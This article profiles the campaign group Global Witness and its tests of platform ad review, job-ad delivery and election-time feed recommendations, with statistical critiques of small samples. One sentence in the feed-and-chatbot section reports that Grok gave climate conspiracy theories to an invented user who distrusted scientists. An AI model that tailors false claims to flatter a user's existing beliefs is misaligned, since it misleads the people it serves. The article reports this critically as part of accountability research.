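# Global Witness and its investigations into AI chatbots, platforms and tech lobbying

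## What is Global Witness, and why does it investigate technology companies?

Global Witness is an investigative campaign group with offices in London, Washington and Brussels. Charmian Gooch, Patrick Alley and Simon Taylor founded it in 1993 to expose the links between natural resources, conflict and corruption. For most of its history it has investigated loggers, diamond traders, oil companies and the banks that finance them. Since 2021 it has also published investigations of technology companies. Its researchers submit adverts that break a platform's rules, open new accounts to see what the feed shows them, and question chatbots while posing as different kinds of user. This work is part of the group's "digital threats" campaign, which now covers social media platforms, their algorithms and AI.

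### Origins and method

The founders developed their method in Cambodia. In early 1995 they posed as timber buyers and visited logging camps near the Thai border to document how Thai companies were paying the Khmer Rouge for hardwood. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement responsible for the Cambodian genocide, was by then an insurgency funded partly by such sales. The investigators used hidden cameras and a cover story taken from a James Bond film, according to Global Witness' *Annual report and financial statements 2023*. They published their findings in March 1995, and in May Cambodia banned timber exports. Global Witness estimates that the movement lost $10 million to $20 million a month, though press accounts have given a lower figure of near $90 million a year. It claims only "a role" in the Khmer Rouge's demise a couple of years later.

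Global Witness then turned to diamonds and oil. A 1998 report on Angola traced $3.7 billion in diamond sales by the rebel army UNITA over six years, and the pressure that followed helped produce the Kimberley Process, an international scheme for certifying that rough diamonds have not funded wars. In 1999 Taylor launched a campaign on oil and corruption which, according to Global Witness' *Our people*, began the global call for extractive companies to disclose what they pay to governments. Each time, the group gathered evidence in the field, used it to embarrass an industry, and then asked for a rule that would bind the whole industry. It calls this the "investigate/expose/advocate model".

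Global Witness investigates technology companies using the same model and much of the same undercover approach. To test a platform, researchers submit an advert that breaks its rules, as any customer would, note whether the platform approves it, and withdraw it before publication. Like the investigators who posed as timber buyers, they find out what a business is willing to sell by offering to buy it. But the investigators in Cambodia documented a trade that was already going on, whereas a test advert creates the transaction it records, and this difference affects everything the tests can show.

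### The digital threats campaign

The campaign's first investigations came out in 2021. One examined Facebook's algorithm in Myanmar, and another examined whether the platform's software was showing some job adverts mostly to men and others mostly to women. Once Facebook accepts an advert, its software chooses which users see it within the audience the advertiser allows, a process called ad delivery. An employer can therefore ask to reach all adults in a country and still reach mainly one sex. Global Witness complained to regulators, and in its 2023 report it listed as a success that Meta, Facebook's owner, would have to answer questions in the EU about possible gender bias in its algorithms.

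In later tests, Global Witness examined an earlier stage, ad review, when automated and human checks determine whether a platform accepts an advert. By September 2023 it had published an online map of ten such tests around the world, most of them on hate speech or false claims about elections. The campaign also examines the unpaid posts that users see. A recommendation algorithm chooses and orders the posts in a feed, including posts from accounts the user does not follow, and researchers study it by setting up a new account and recording what appears. The campaign turned to chatbots last, as companies began to build them into search engines and messaging services.

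Two European laws are relevant to all of these investigations. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as harm to elections. The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, and further duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. Both laws give a campaign group somewhere to take its evidence. Global Witness mentioned stress-testing new EU legislation in its plans for 2024, so its tests were meant to probe the law as well as the companies.

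Global Witness, a group known for its work on blood diamonds, most often justifies its technology investigations as a defence of democracy. It argues that climate action needs healthy democracies, and that online hate and disinformation damage them by poisoning public debate, eroding trust in institutions and silencing people who ought to be heard, while platforms profit from divisive content. The argument is plausible, but so broad that it could cover almost any harm to public life. It also fits the group's early work on job adverts badly, since a skewed job advert is a matter of discrimination and has little to do with forests or oil.

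Global Witness also investigates technology companies because the conduct of platforms can directly affect discussion of climate change, a subject the group cares about. This reason is narrower than a general theory of democracy and easier to test. Writing in the development magazine D+C, Global Witness describes harassment of climate scientists, activists and environmental defenders as a less obvious form of climate disinformation, because it aims to silence them. The group had surveyed 468 climate scientists worldwide in 2023, and reported that half of those with more than ten published articles had faced online abuse. Among the scientists who had faced abuse, 41% said it made them less likely to post about climate issues.

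### The 2025 survey of defenders

For over a decade, Global Witness has counted the killings of land and environmental defenders, its term for people who resist mines, dams, logging and similar projects, often on their own land. It recorded at least 177 killings in 2022. A survey published in 2025 connects this work to its investigations of technology companies. Of the more than 200 defenders surveyed, 92% reported online abuse or harassment linked to their work.

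Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, reported that 77% of respondents had experienced attacks on their work or character, and 65% had seen others share their images online without permission. 61% had experienced cyberattacks, and 58% had experienced doxxing, the publication of private details such as a home address. More respondents reported abuse on Facebook (62%) than on X (37%), WhatsApp (36%) or Instagram (26%). Meta owns three of those four platforms, so the survey report assigned it a large share of the responsibility.

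The 92% figure describes the survey's respondents better than it describes defenders in general, because the sample may not be representative. There is no register of the world's defenders from which to draw a random sample, so the survey reached only people whom Global Witness and its contacts could find and who chose to answer. Defenders who have suffered abuse have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about it, and those in touch with international campaigners may be more visible and so more exposed. Facebook may rank first among platforms because it is more dangerous or because more defenders use it, and the raw percentages can't show which. Even if the true rate were half as high, though, abuse would still be common among defenders.

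It is harder to show whether the abuse leads to harm offline, and here the group relies more on cases. According to The Canary, a Global Witness report on Guatemala found that coordinated harassment and disinformation make it easier to criminalise defenders. As a result, defenders can lose their standing in their own communities long before they appear in court. Ava Lee, who leads the campaign, argues that the companies could do much more if they chose. The Daily Climate's *Online harassment is putting environmental defenders at risk* quotes her remarks, in which she points to the companies' wealth and says that safer platforms would give the world a better chance of addressing the climate crisis.

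### The change of identity in 2025

Global Witness rebranded in February 2025. Something More, a design agency in Leeds, had accepted the brief in early 2024. Prolific North's *Yorkshire studio helps Global Witness sharpen its fight against climate destruction* says the rebrand was meant to expose how the industries fuelling the climate crisis profit from destruction, and to make sure that people on the front line are heard. Global Witness now said on its website that it "challenges the power of climate-wrecking companies" and sides with those who resist them.

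That sentence does not mention social media or AI. The group's earlier description of itself did, at least in outline. Global Witness then wanted "the online world to be free from misinformation and hate", and named the climate emergency and attacks on civic space as its two main concerns. A reader who compared only the two descriptions might conclude that the digital campaign had ended.

Global Witness continued to investigate technology companies as well as climate issues after its rebrand. In early 2025, the home page with its new slogan listed a test of what TikTok and X recommended to non-partisan users before the German election among its latest articles. Bdaily's *Something More delivers Global Witness rebrand* (2025) included the role of technology in civic space among the group's areas of work, along with deforestation, fossil fuels and critical minerals. In December 2025, the group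 issued a press release, carried by Common Dreams (2025), on how chatbots answered two invented users, one with conventional scientific beliefs and one more inclined to conspiracy theories.

Even so, more of Global Witness's digital work now concerns climate, though the group continues its tests around elections. Its plans for 2024 included finding a strategy against online climate disinformation, and it now has a Climate Disinformation Unit, which investigated four major chatbots. The turn towards climate began well before the rebrand. Mike Davis became chief executive in 2020, and when the group relaunched an earlier version of its website, it announced a new direction, towards the climate movement and the protection of civic freedoms. Davis's introduction to the 2023 annual report also used the phrase "climate-wrecking companies".

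### Governance, money and partners

Global Witness is a company limited by guarantee, which cannot distribute its assets to its members or directors. It is not a registered charity in the UK, but it has tax-exempt status in the United States. A separate British charity, Global Witness Trust, raises money for the charitable parts of its work, and a Belgian association manages its European activities. Kirsty Lang, a journalist and broadcaster, chairs the board, which sets strategy and meets quarterly. In September 2025, the board's fourteen members still included the three founders, who had given up their executive posts after 2023.

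Income in 2023 came to £11.05 million. Trusts and foundations gave 74% of it, governments 9% and individuals 2%, with most of the rest coming from other NGOs and multilateral bodies. The largest funders that year, adding together the grants that Global Witness lists in different parts of its accounts, were these:

| Funder | Amount in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Open Society Foundations | £2,299,000 |
| Postcode Justice Trust (People's Postcode Lottery) | £1,150,000 |
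| European Climate Foundation | £878,000 |
| Norwegian Agency for Development Cooperation | £795,000 |
| Arcadia | £660,000 |
| Oak Foundation | £590,000 |
| Ford Foundation | £529,000 |
| Nationale Postcode Loterij | £426,000 |
| Skoll Foundation | £424,000 |
| Tilia Fund | £409,000 |
| Luminate | £363,000 |

Global Witness spent £787,000 on its digital threats campaign in 2023, about 8% of its campaign spending and slightly less than the £824,000 it spent in 2022. It spent nearly four times as much on fossil fuels. The digital threats budget is tiny by the standards of the companies being tested, which partly explains why Global Witness prefers tests that need little more than an advertiser's account, a phone or a list of questions.

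Global Witness's revenue rose to $19.9 million in 2024, from $13.6 million, and its expenses were $16.3 million, according to its US tax filing in ProPublica's *Global Witness*. The group had forecast a jump in income because of a $6.8 million grant for 2024 and 2025 from the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, so the increase doesn't show that its technology work grew at the same rate. Global Witness Trust gave the group £2.28 million in 2024, most of it from postcode lotteries in Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden, along with £207,800 from the Irish government. Global Witness Trust's *Report and Financial Statements 31 December 2024* (2024) still lists tackling digital threats to democracy among the year's six campaigning priorities.

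Luminate, the last funder in the table, deserves the most attention here because it has a declared interest in technology policy. It is a philanthropic organisation founded by eBay's creator, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam. One of its vice presidents, Juana Kweitel, sits on the board of Global Witness, whose staff page lists "combating digital threats through policy reform" as part of her work at Luminate. Luminate's 2023 funding equalled nearly half the cost of the digital campaign, although £202,000 of it was unrestricted. The link is public, and Kweitel joined the board in 2016, about five years before the campaign's first investigations came out, so her seat is very unlikely to have been tied to a grant for it. A funder's interest could have some influence on which companies Global Witness tests and which remedies it asks for, but it cannot change whether a platform approved a given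 advert. The 2023 report names no technology company among the group's supporters, though it lists only donors who agreed to be acknowledged.

Global Witness ran several of its best-known tests with partners. It worked with Foxglove, a British non-profit that brings legal cases against technology companies, on a test of hate speech adverts before Kenya's 2022 election. That autumn it ran a test of election disinformation in the United States with the Cybersecurity for Democracy team at New York University, and before India's 2024 election it ran one on YouTube with the digital rights organisation Access Now. The university team brings technical expertise, and Access Now has its own staff and contacts in the countries concerned. A partner's involvement should not count as an independent replication, because a joint test is still a single test. Global Witness has also campaigned within People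 vs Big Tech, a coalition of civil society groups that wants tighter rules for the largest platforms.

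## What do its advertising tests show?

Facebook, YouTube and TikTok have repeatedly approved test adverts that their own rules ban, and on several occasions a platform approved every advert in the batch. The tests cannot show how often the companies make this mistake across all the adverts they review, because the batches are small and the researchers chose what went into them. Global Witness's separate work on who sees job adverts led to a ruling against Meta by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in February 2025.

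### How a test advert works

For the Myanmar test, Global Witness's researchers took eight statements about the Rohingya, a persecuted Muslim minority, from a report by a United Nations fact-finding mission. They made each statement into an image, submitted it to Facebook as an advert in Burmese, and scheduled it for a future date. They deleted the adverts after Facebook told them whether it had approved them. According to Progressive Voice's *Facebook approves adverts containing hate speech inciting violence and genocide* (2022), a repost of Global Witness's report, ad review relies mainly on automated tools, and Facebook discloses little about how they work.

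The later tests follow much the same steps. For *Votes will not be counted* (2024), a report on India by Access Now and Global Witness, researchers wrote 16 short pieces of election disinformation in English, translated them into Hindi and Telugu, and turned each version into a video of black text on a coloured background. They submitted the 48 videos from three YouTube accounts and allowed up to a day for review, since YouTube says it reviews most adverts within one business day.

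Global Witness tests with adverts because ordinary posts go live at once, so testing with posts would spread hate speech. Meta says it holds adverts to an "even stricter" standard than posts, so Global Witness reasons that text that passes ad review would be even more likely to stay up as a post.

### Hate speech on Facebook in 2022

Facebook approved all eight Burmese adverts. Some called for killing Rohingya and others compared them to animals. Facebook had already admitted playing a role in inciting violence in Myanmar. It had since hired dozens of reviewers who spoke the country's languages and invested in software to flag Burmese hate speech.

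In June, Global Witness published a second test, *Now is the time to kill*, on Ethiopia, which was then in a civil war. The researchers chose 12 of the worst Amharic examples they could find, four attacking each of the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan peoples. Facebook approved all 12, and Meta conceded that it should not have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that Global Witness submitted two more a week later and Facebook approved those too.

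All 12 Ethiopian texts had appeared as Facebook posts that people reported. Seven of the posts were no longer on the site, yet Facebook's ad review approved the same wording. This is embarrassing for the company, but it also weakens the argument that Facebook must moderate posts less well than adverts. Other users can see and report a post, which nobody outside the company can do with an advert awaiting approval.

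Before Kenya's August election, Facebook immediately approved 17 of 20 test adverts, according to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*. It flagged the other three, all in English, for poor grammar and profanity. The researchers corrected the grammar and removed the profanity, and Facebook approved the adverts even though they still contained calls to violence. After Meta published an account of its election preparations, Global Witness resubmitted two adverts to see whether anything had changed. Facebook approved both, according to WHYY's *In a 3rd test, Facebook still fails to block hate speech* (2022).

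A test in Norway makes it harder to blame these results on languages that few of Meta's staff speak. Facebook approved all 12 adverts, three of them in English, including text from the manifesto of Anders Behring Breivik, the far-right terrorist who murdered 77 people in 2011. Global Witness gathered these cases in its *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023), addressed to the body Meta created to review its moderation decisions.

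### Election disinformation, 2022 to 2024

The election tests gave more varied results. In August 2022, Facebook approved all ten Portuguese test adverts, which contained false claims about Brazil's election. According to *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on repeated failures by Meta* (2023), by Global Witness and NetLab, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, Facebook approved only four of the same ten when the researchers resubmitted them in September. Facebook also approved five of ten new adverts.

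The test before the US midterm elections that autumn is the most useful for comparing companies, because the researchers gave the same 20 adverts to three platforms. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* reports that TikTok, which bans all political advertising, approved 18. YouTube rejected all 20 and banned the channel that hosted them. Facebook approved five in a first round and seven in a second two days later.

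In 2024, Global Witness tested platforms before elections in India, Ireland, Britain and the United States. It ran two tests in Ireland. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ireland* (2024) includes extracts from the first, held before the European elections in June. The Journal's *TikTok approved 'obvious' election-related disinformation ads, including in Irish language* (2024) covers the second, held before the general election in November. The British test, which Global Witness (2024) ran with the news outlet Democracy for Sale, was the only one in which no platform approved any of the ads. Oremus (2024), a Washington Post journalist, reported the results of the American test.

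| Date | Content and language | Adverts per platform | Approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2022 | Myanmar: hate speech (Burmese) | 8 | Facebook 8 | Global Witness |
| Jun 2022 | Ethiopia: hate speech (Amharic) | 12, then 2 | Facebook 12, then 2 | Global Witness |
| Jul 2022 | Kenya: hate speech (English, Swahili) | 20, then 2 | Facebook 20 (three after edits), then 2 | Global Witness |
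| Aug 2022 | Brazil: election (Portuguese) | 10 | Facebook 10 | Global Witness and NetLab |
| Sep 2022 | Brazil: election (Portuguese) | Same 10, plus 10 new | Facebook 4 of the old, 5 of the new | Global Witness and NetLab |
| Oct 2022 | Brazil: election (Portuguese) | September's 10 new adverts again | Facebook 5 | Global Witness and NetLab |
| Oct 2022 | US: election (English, Spanish) | 20 | TikTok 18, YouTube 0, Facebook 5 (7 two days later) | Cybersecurity for Democracy |
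| Nov 2022 | US: death threats to election workers (English, Spanish) | 20 | Facebook 15 | Global Witness |
| By Mar 2023 | Norway: hate speech and disinformation (Norwegian, English) | 12 | Facebook 12 | Global Witness |
| Jan 2023 | Brazil: calls for violence (Portuguese) | 16 | Facebook 14 | Global Witness and NetLab |
| Feb–Mar 2024 | India: election (English, Hindi, Telugu) | 48 | YouTube 48 | Access Now and Global Witness |
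| May 2024 | Ireland: European election | 16 | TikTok 16, YouTube 2, X 0 | Business & Human Rights Resource Centre |
| Mid-2024 | UK: general election | 4 | TikTok 0, YouTube 0 | Global Witness |
| Sep 2024 | US: presidential election | 8 | TikTok 4, Facebook 1, YouTube 0 | Oremus |
| Nov 2024 | Ireland: general election (English, Irish) | 14 in each language | TikTok 3 English, 8 Irish | The Journal |

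YouTube also approved every election advert in a Brazilian test run at the same time as the American one in October 2022, though Cybersecurity for Democracy does not say how many there were.

A platform may reject an advert without recognising it as false. In the 2024 American test, YouTube rejected four adverts and paused the account pending proof of the researchers' identity. They declined to provide it, so YouTube never reviewed the other four. TikTok rejected the adverts that named a candidate and approved those that did not, which suggests that its system screened for names. The tests also varied in difficulty. In 2022 Global Witness deliberately used plain language, but in the American test of 2024 and the Irish test that November it replaced some letters with numbers and symbols, as people do to evade moderation. TikTok's approvals fell from 18 of 20 adverts to four of eight, which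 is probably a real improvement because the 2024 adverts were harder to catch, but eight adverts are too few to measure it.

### The companies' replies

The companies correctly point out that none of the prohibited adverts in these tests ever ran. Their more substantial argument is that approval is only one stage of review. Google said of the Indian test that passing an initial technical check does not guarantee that an advert will run, and that the researchers deleted theirs before the remaining reviews could take place. In a longer statement to ThePrint (*YouTube okayed ads with polls disinfo, report finds*, 2024), it called the approval an "initial automated label" and said its systems would have blocked or removed any advert that broke the rules. Meta said it reviews adverts in several layers, before and after they go live. TikTok said an advert may be reviewed again once it reaches a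 certain number of impressions or users report it.

Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, made a similar point to Oremus. Many platforms don't screen adverts for content violations before they run, she said, so the American test mainly showed whether a platform could recognise an advert as political and ask the advertiser for verification.

Global Witness and Access Now answer that an advertiser can publish within hours during a campaign, and that the harm is done once people see the advert. This is a fair criticism of relying on later checks, but it doesn't show how well those checks work. The American test of 2022 gives Google's argument some support, because YouTube rejected half of the adverts within a day and the rest over the next few days. The researchers in India waited no more than a day, so they may have missed some later rejections. Even so, YouTube had rejected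 half of the American adverts by that point and none of the Indian ones.

Adverts that ran are better evidence about later checks. NetLab searched Meta's public library of adverts and found 160 about Brazil's electoral system that ran between 26 June and 31 July 2022, including 27 that attacked the system. In the months after the vote, it found 185 connected to the campaign for a coup. Global Witness also paid £10 to run a harmless political advert on TikTok before the European elections. The advert broke TikTok's ban on political advertising but received 12,000 impressions before the money ran out, according to eNCA's *TikTok fails 'disinformation test' before EU vote, study shows*. The later checks did not stop this advert, but one harmless advert is weak evidence of how TikTok would have treated a dangerous one.

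Meta has also objected repeatedly that the samples are very small and do not represent the political adverts it reviews every day. In response to the Brazilian tests, it cited the 140,000 posts it had removed and the 250,000 unauthorised political adverts it had rejected around Brazil's previous election. Global Witness replies that nobody can judge such totals without knowing how much Facebook missed. It accepts that its samples are small, but says much larger tests would require an outsider to open many accounts, which Meta forbids. It adds that its adverts were blatant, so a system that misses them will probably do worse with subtler material.

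YouTube rejected all 20 American adverts in 2022 while TikTok approved 18 of them, which supports Global Witness's view that platforms could catch this material. Global Witness also argues that the companies put more effort into moderation in the United States and Europe than elsewhere. YouTube's record fits that claim well, because it approved every advert in Brazil and India and almost none in the United States, Britain and Ireland. Facebook's record fits less well, because it approved every advert in Norway and 15 of 20 death threats in the United States. TikTok's worst results in the table come from the United States and Ireland.

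Language can affect whether adverts are approved, even within a single country. In November 2024, TikTok approved more than twice as many adverts in Irish as in English. TikTok had reported 1,498 moderators working in English and none in Irish (Jones, 2024, *TikTok accused of failing to tackle election disinformation in Ireland*).

The repeat tests suggest that publicity can help. Facebook approved all ten of the original Brazilian adverts in August but only four in the second round. If the 14 approvals had been spread at random across the two rounds, all ten August adverts would have been approved only about once in 185 times. Facebook also approved only five of ten new adverts, so the improvement was not limited to those it had already seen. After the Kenyan test, the Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote that the pressure had helped its teams improve their AI systems, according to Foxglove's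 *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022). But the follow-up adverts in Ethiopia and Kenya had passed just as easily as the first ones. Facebook's review was also inconsistent, because when Global Witness resubmitted the newer Brazilian adverts in October, it approved a different five.

### What eight approvals out of eight can prove

If Facebook approves a fixed share *p* of all Burmese hate speech adverts, and researchers pick eight at random, the chance that Facebook approves all eight is *p*⁸. If *p* were 69%, that chance would be about 5%, and it would be smaller at any lower rate. Eight approvals out of eight are therefore hard to reconcile with a true rate below 69%, which statisticians call the one-sided 95% lower bound.

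The researchers took their eight examples from a UN report because the examples were real and severe, rather than choosing at random. Nobody outside Facebook has a list of all such adverts from which to draw a random sample. The 69% figure therefore doesn't measure what share of the hateful adverts people actually submit gets through. Global Witness may well be right that its examples were easier to detect than most, in which case the true rate could be higher, but the test can't confirm that.

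The calculation also assumes that each decision is independent. It gives a lower bound of 94% for YouTube's 48 approvals in India, but those adverts were 16 texts in three languages, and counting only the texts lowers the bound to 83%. The Irish test of May 2024 is more extreme. TikTok said its software had correctly flagged all 16 adverts as possibly political, and a single human moderator then approved every one by mistake. If so, the 16 approvals are closer to one error than to 16, and a sample of one gives a lower bound of 5%. TikTok's explanation is still a weak defence, because it means one person could let through an entire disinformation campaign.

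The Myanmar result does prove, more narrowly, that Facebook's ad review failed there in March 2022. Four years after Facebook promised to do better in Myanmar, the review approved eight clear calls for hatred or violence that the United Nations had already published as examples. A company that claims to check adverts before they appear should have caught at least some of them, so no larger sample is needed.

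### Who sees a job advert

Global Witness used job adverts to test who Meta shows adverts to after approving them. It let these adverts run, so Meta could not reply that nobody saw them. In the 2021 UK test, it posted adverts for real jobs without targeting either sex and left Facebook's software to choose the audience. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advert for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

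This can happen without anyone at Facebook intending it. An advertiser usually wants clicks, so the software estimates how likely each user is to respond and favours the likeliest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of men and 1% of women would click on an advert for a mechanic's job. If the software showed it to equal numbers of each, a quarter of the clicks would come from women. If it predicted clicks from sex alone and always chose the likeliest users, it would show the advert only to men until it ran out of them. A moderate difference in interest would become an almost complete difference in who hears about the job. The software would then gain more evidence about men and hardly any about women, so it would have little chance to correct its estimates.

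Removing gender from the data might not solve the problem, because the pages people follow and the sites they visit can reveal much the same information. Competition between advertisers can also skew an audience. If shops pay more to reach women, a job advert with a small budget will reach fewer of them. But that would tend to push every job advert towards men, whereas Facebook showed the adverts for nursery nurses and psychologists mostly to women.

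Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most, and that it was reviewing the findings. It was also considering whether to extend limits on targeting beyond the United States and Canada, where it had stopped employers from choosing an audience by age or gender after civil rights groups sued. Global Witness had also found that Facebook approved job adverts that explicitly excluded women or people over 55, asking only that the advertiser confirm it was complying with Facebook's non-discrimination policy. The researchers withdrew those adverts before publication.

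### The complaints and the Dutch ruling

Global Witness took the British findings to two regulators. It asked the Equality and Human Rights Commission, in a submission by barrister Schona Jolly, to investigate whether Facebook was breaching the Equality Act. It also asked the Information Commissioner's Office to consider data protection law. Global Witness later reported similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to CNN journalist Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, these findings led to four complaints by Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, and Fondation des Femmes in France.

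On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook adverts in Europe, had engaged in prohibited indirect gender discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification, so complainants don't have to prove that anyone at Meta meant to keep women away from mechanics' jobs.

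Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, has summarised the Institute's reasoning. The Institute treated the display of job adverts as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, which bars providers from discriminating. It found that Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the data points in its algorithm, and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it, and had not shown that it did so.

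That reasoning suits the evidence an outside group can collect. Global Witness had no access to Facebook's code or data, so it could only place adverts and record who saw them. Once those records were enough to shift the burden of proof to Meta, the company's silence about how its system worked counted against it.

The ruling is not legally binding, but a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI, told CNN that it could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or to orders to change the algorithm. Meta declined to comment. In 2023 it said it did not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender, a restriction that by then covered more than 40 European countries and territories as well as the United States and Canada. This does not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted its adverts by gender.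 In the United States, Meta has also changed the algorithm that delivers job, housing and credit adverts, after a series of lawsuits.

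## What do its tests of social media feeds and AI chatbots show?

In early 2025, TikTok and X showed mostly right-wing political content to new accounts that Global Witness set up to look politically neutral. Larger academic audits in Germany also found the far right over-represented, but TikTok gave two parties on the left an even bigger boost relative to what they posted. The feed tests are therefore good evidence that the feeds were skewed, but poor evidence that the platforms favour the right. The chatbot tests are smaller. In the most striking one, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, gave climate conspiracy theories to an invented user who distrusted scientists, while Meta AI gave much the same answers to every user.

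### The German test

A feed normally reflects what its user has followed, liked and watched, which makes it hard to separate the algorithm's effect from the user's habits. Global Witness tried to remove the influence of those habits in a test before Germany's federal election of February 2025. Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) reports that the researchers reset their phones to factory settings and opened new accounts on TikTok, X and Instagram. Each account followed only the eight official accounts of four major parties and their leaders. The researchers read or watched the five latest posts from each, then opened the "For You" feed and recorded what appeared.

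The researchers coded each political post by whether it leaned left or right, whether it supported a particular party, and whether it came from one of the eight accounts. Right-leaning posts made up 74% of the political content on TikTok, 72% on X and 59% on Instagram. The clearest result comes from posts by accounts the researchers had not followed, because the platform alone selected those posts. Among those that supported a party, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X supported Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party then polling at about 20%.

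Instagram's milder result is weak evidence of how it recommends strangers' posts. The eight followed accounts supplied 96% of what it showed, compared with 8% on TikTok, so Instagram had almost no opportunity to skew the feed through such recommendations.

### Romania and Poland

Global Witness ran similar tests on TikTok before presidential elections in Romania and Poland that spring. In a parliamentary question, *Inquiry on DSA enforcement*, European Parliament members Barna and Vasile-Voiculescu (2025) wrote that TikTok in Romania disproportionately showed far-right content to users whose interests had started out balanced. Barna's European party went further and said the algorithm "systematically amplified" such content, but a handful of test accounts cannot establish that.

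In March 2025, TikTok said it had removed a network of more than 27,000 fake accounts that promoted the far-right party AUR and Călin Georgescu, a candidate whom the authorities had barred from Romania's election. The Sun (Malaysia) reported the figure in *Romania far right rides TikTok wave in election re-run*. If other such networks survived, they could have filled the feed with far-right posts even if the ranking itself was not at fault, though TikTok would still be responsible for failing to find them.

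In Poland, the test accounts' feeds contained twice as much far-right and nationalist content as centrist and left-wing content, and five times as much content supporting the nationalist Karol Nawrocki as supporting the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski. Global Witness pointed out that Trzaskowski's official account was more popular, with 12,000 more followers and nearly a million more likes. But most posts about a candidate in a feed may come from other people's accounts, so the official account's popularity is a weak guide to what a neutral feed would contain.

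### TikTok's objections

TikTok called the studies methodologically flawed. It told Brussels Signal (*Flawed methods or right wing tilt*, 2025) that each relied on three to nine accounts, that sessions lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and that Global Witness had neither used a control group nor repeated its tests. It also said the researchers' own actions had probably influenced what the algorithm recommended. Global Witness replied that TikTok had repeatedly failed to explain how it ranks election content, and that this was the best method available until TikTok gave researchers better access. Limited access is a fair explanation for the tests' small size, but it doesn't make their results more accurate.

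The number of accounts matters more than the number of posts. Once an algorithm registers that a user watched one AfD video, it becomes more likely to show that account another, so a hundred posts in one feed provide less evidence than a hundred posts from separate accounts. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of posts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of posts per account and *ρ* is the correlation between posts in the same feed.

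Suppose, with invented numbers, that three accounts each record 100 party-political posts and that *ρ* is 0.2. The divisor is 20.8, so the 300 posts carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. If 78% of them support one party, the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to about 21, and the party's true share could be from 57% to 99%. Even 57% is well above the 25% expected from an equal split among four parties, but the exact figure would deserve little weight.

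TikTok's complaint about the researchers' actions also has some merit. Watching five posts from each account equalised the number of posts but not necessarily the viewing time. A Wall Street Journal audit found that a few extra seconds on a video were enough to steer a TikTok feed towards related subjects. If AfD videos were longer, or if a researcher lingered on a provocative clip to work out which party it supported, the test account's viewing history would have shown more interest in the AfD than intended.

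The lack of repetition matters less in Germany than TikTok suggests, because academic researchers audited the same election by other methods. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (Prama, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) examined what users would see if they followed comparable leading politicians from every party in parliament. Using an auditing tool and the public posts of 436 politicians, it found that X's default feed showed more from the AfD than from any other party.

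The best comparison on TikTok is a University of Potsdam study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, summarised in *Democracy in the feed* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025). The team created 268 automated profiles of people aged 21 to 25 on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X, varying their gender, interests and political leanings. Between 22 January and 23 February 2025, the profiles collected 2.6 million videos, 120,605 of them about politics. Across the platforms, the hashtag #afd accounted for 40–50% of political posts, and no other party's share exceeded 25%.

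This study also gives a reason to worry about short sessions. On TikTok, #afd first appeared after 11 to 12 minutes on average, far sooner than other parties' hashtags. A session of 10 to 20 minutes could therefore include #afd but end before the other hashtags appeared. Global Witness's accounts followed parties from the start, so they probably received all kinds of political posts sooner, but the bias from short sessions would still favor its findings.

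### Who posts, and what people watch

The Potsdam team compared each party's share of the videos posted by official party accounts on TikTok with its share of the official videos TikTok showed the profiles. If TikTok had chosen among official videos at random, the two shares would have been about equal.

| Party | Share of uploads | Share of official videos in feeds | Feed share ÷ upload share |
|---|---|---|---|
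| The Left | 9.7% | 27.6% | 2.8 |
| BSW | 3.1% | 8.3% | 2.7 |
| AfD | 21.5% | 37.4% | 1.7 |
| SPD | 24.1% | 14.1% | 0.6 |
| Greens | 16.8% | 6.3% | 0.4 |
| CDU/CSU | 17.1% | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| FDP | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.2 |

The AfD had the largest share of the feed, but a simple tilt to the right would not produce the overall pattern. The Left and BSW, a party that split from The Left, gained more than the AfD relative to their uploads, and the conservative CDU/CSU fared worse than the centre-left SPD.

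Global Witness's design could not have revealed it. Its accounts followed only the AfD, the CDU, the SPD and the Greens, and the party shares it reported for TikTok add up to 100% without The Left or BSW. Taking only those four parties from the Potsdam data, and counting the CSU with the CDU, raises the AfD's share of the feed from 37% to 60%. That is nearer to Global Witness's 78%, although the Potsdam figure covers only official accounts. The choice of parties made the AfD's lead look larger than it was across all parties.

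Most posts about a party come from accounts other than its official ones. Kinast and Marquart, in *#bundestagswahl*, used TikTok's research interface to collect nearly 48,000 videos from February 2025 and counted the party hashtags. The AfD's hashtag was the most common on every day of the campaign, and on election day #afd appeared almost three times as often as the next party's hashtag. University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* reports that ordinary users, both supporters and critics, accounted for most of the AfD's visibility.

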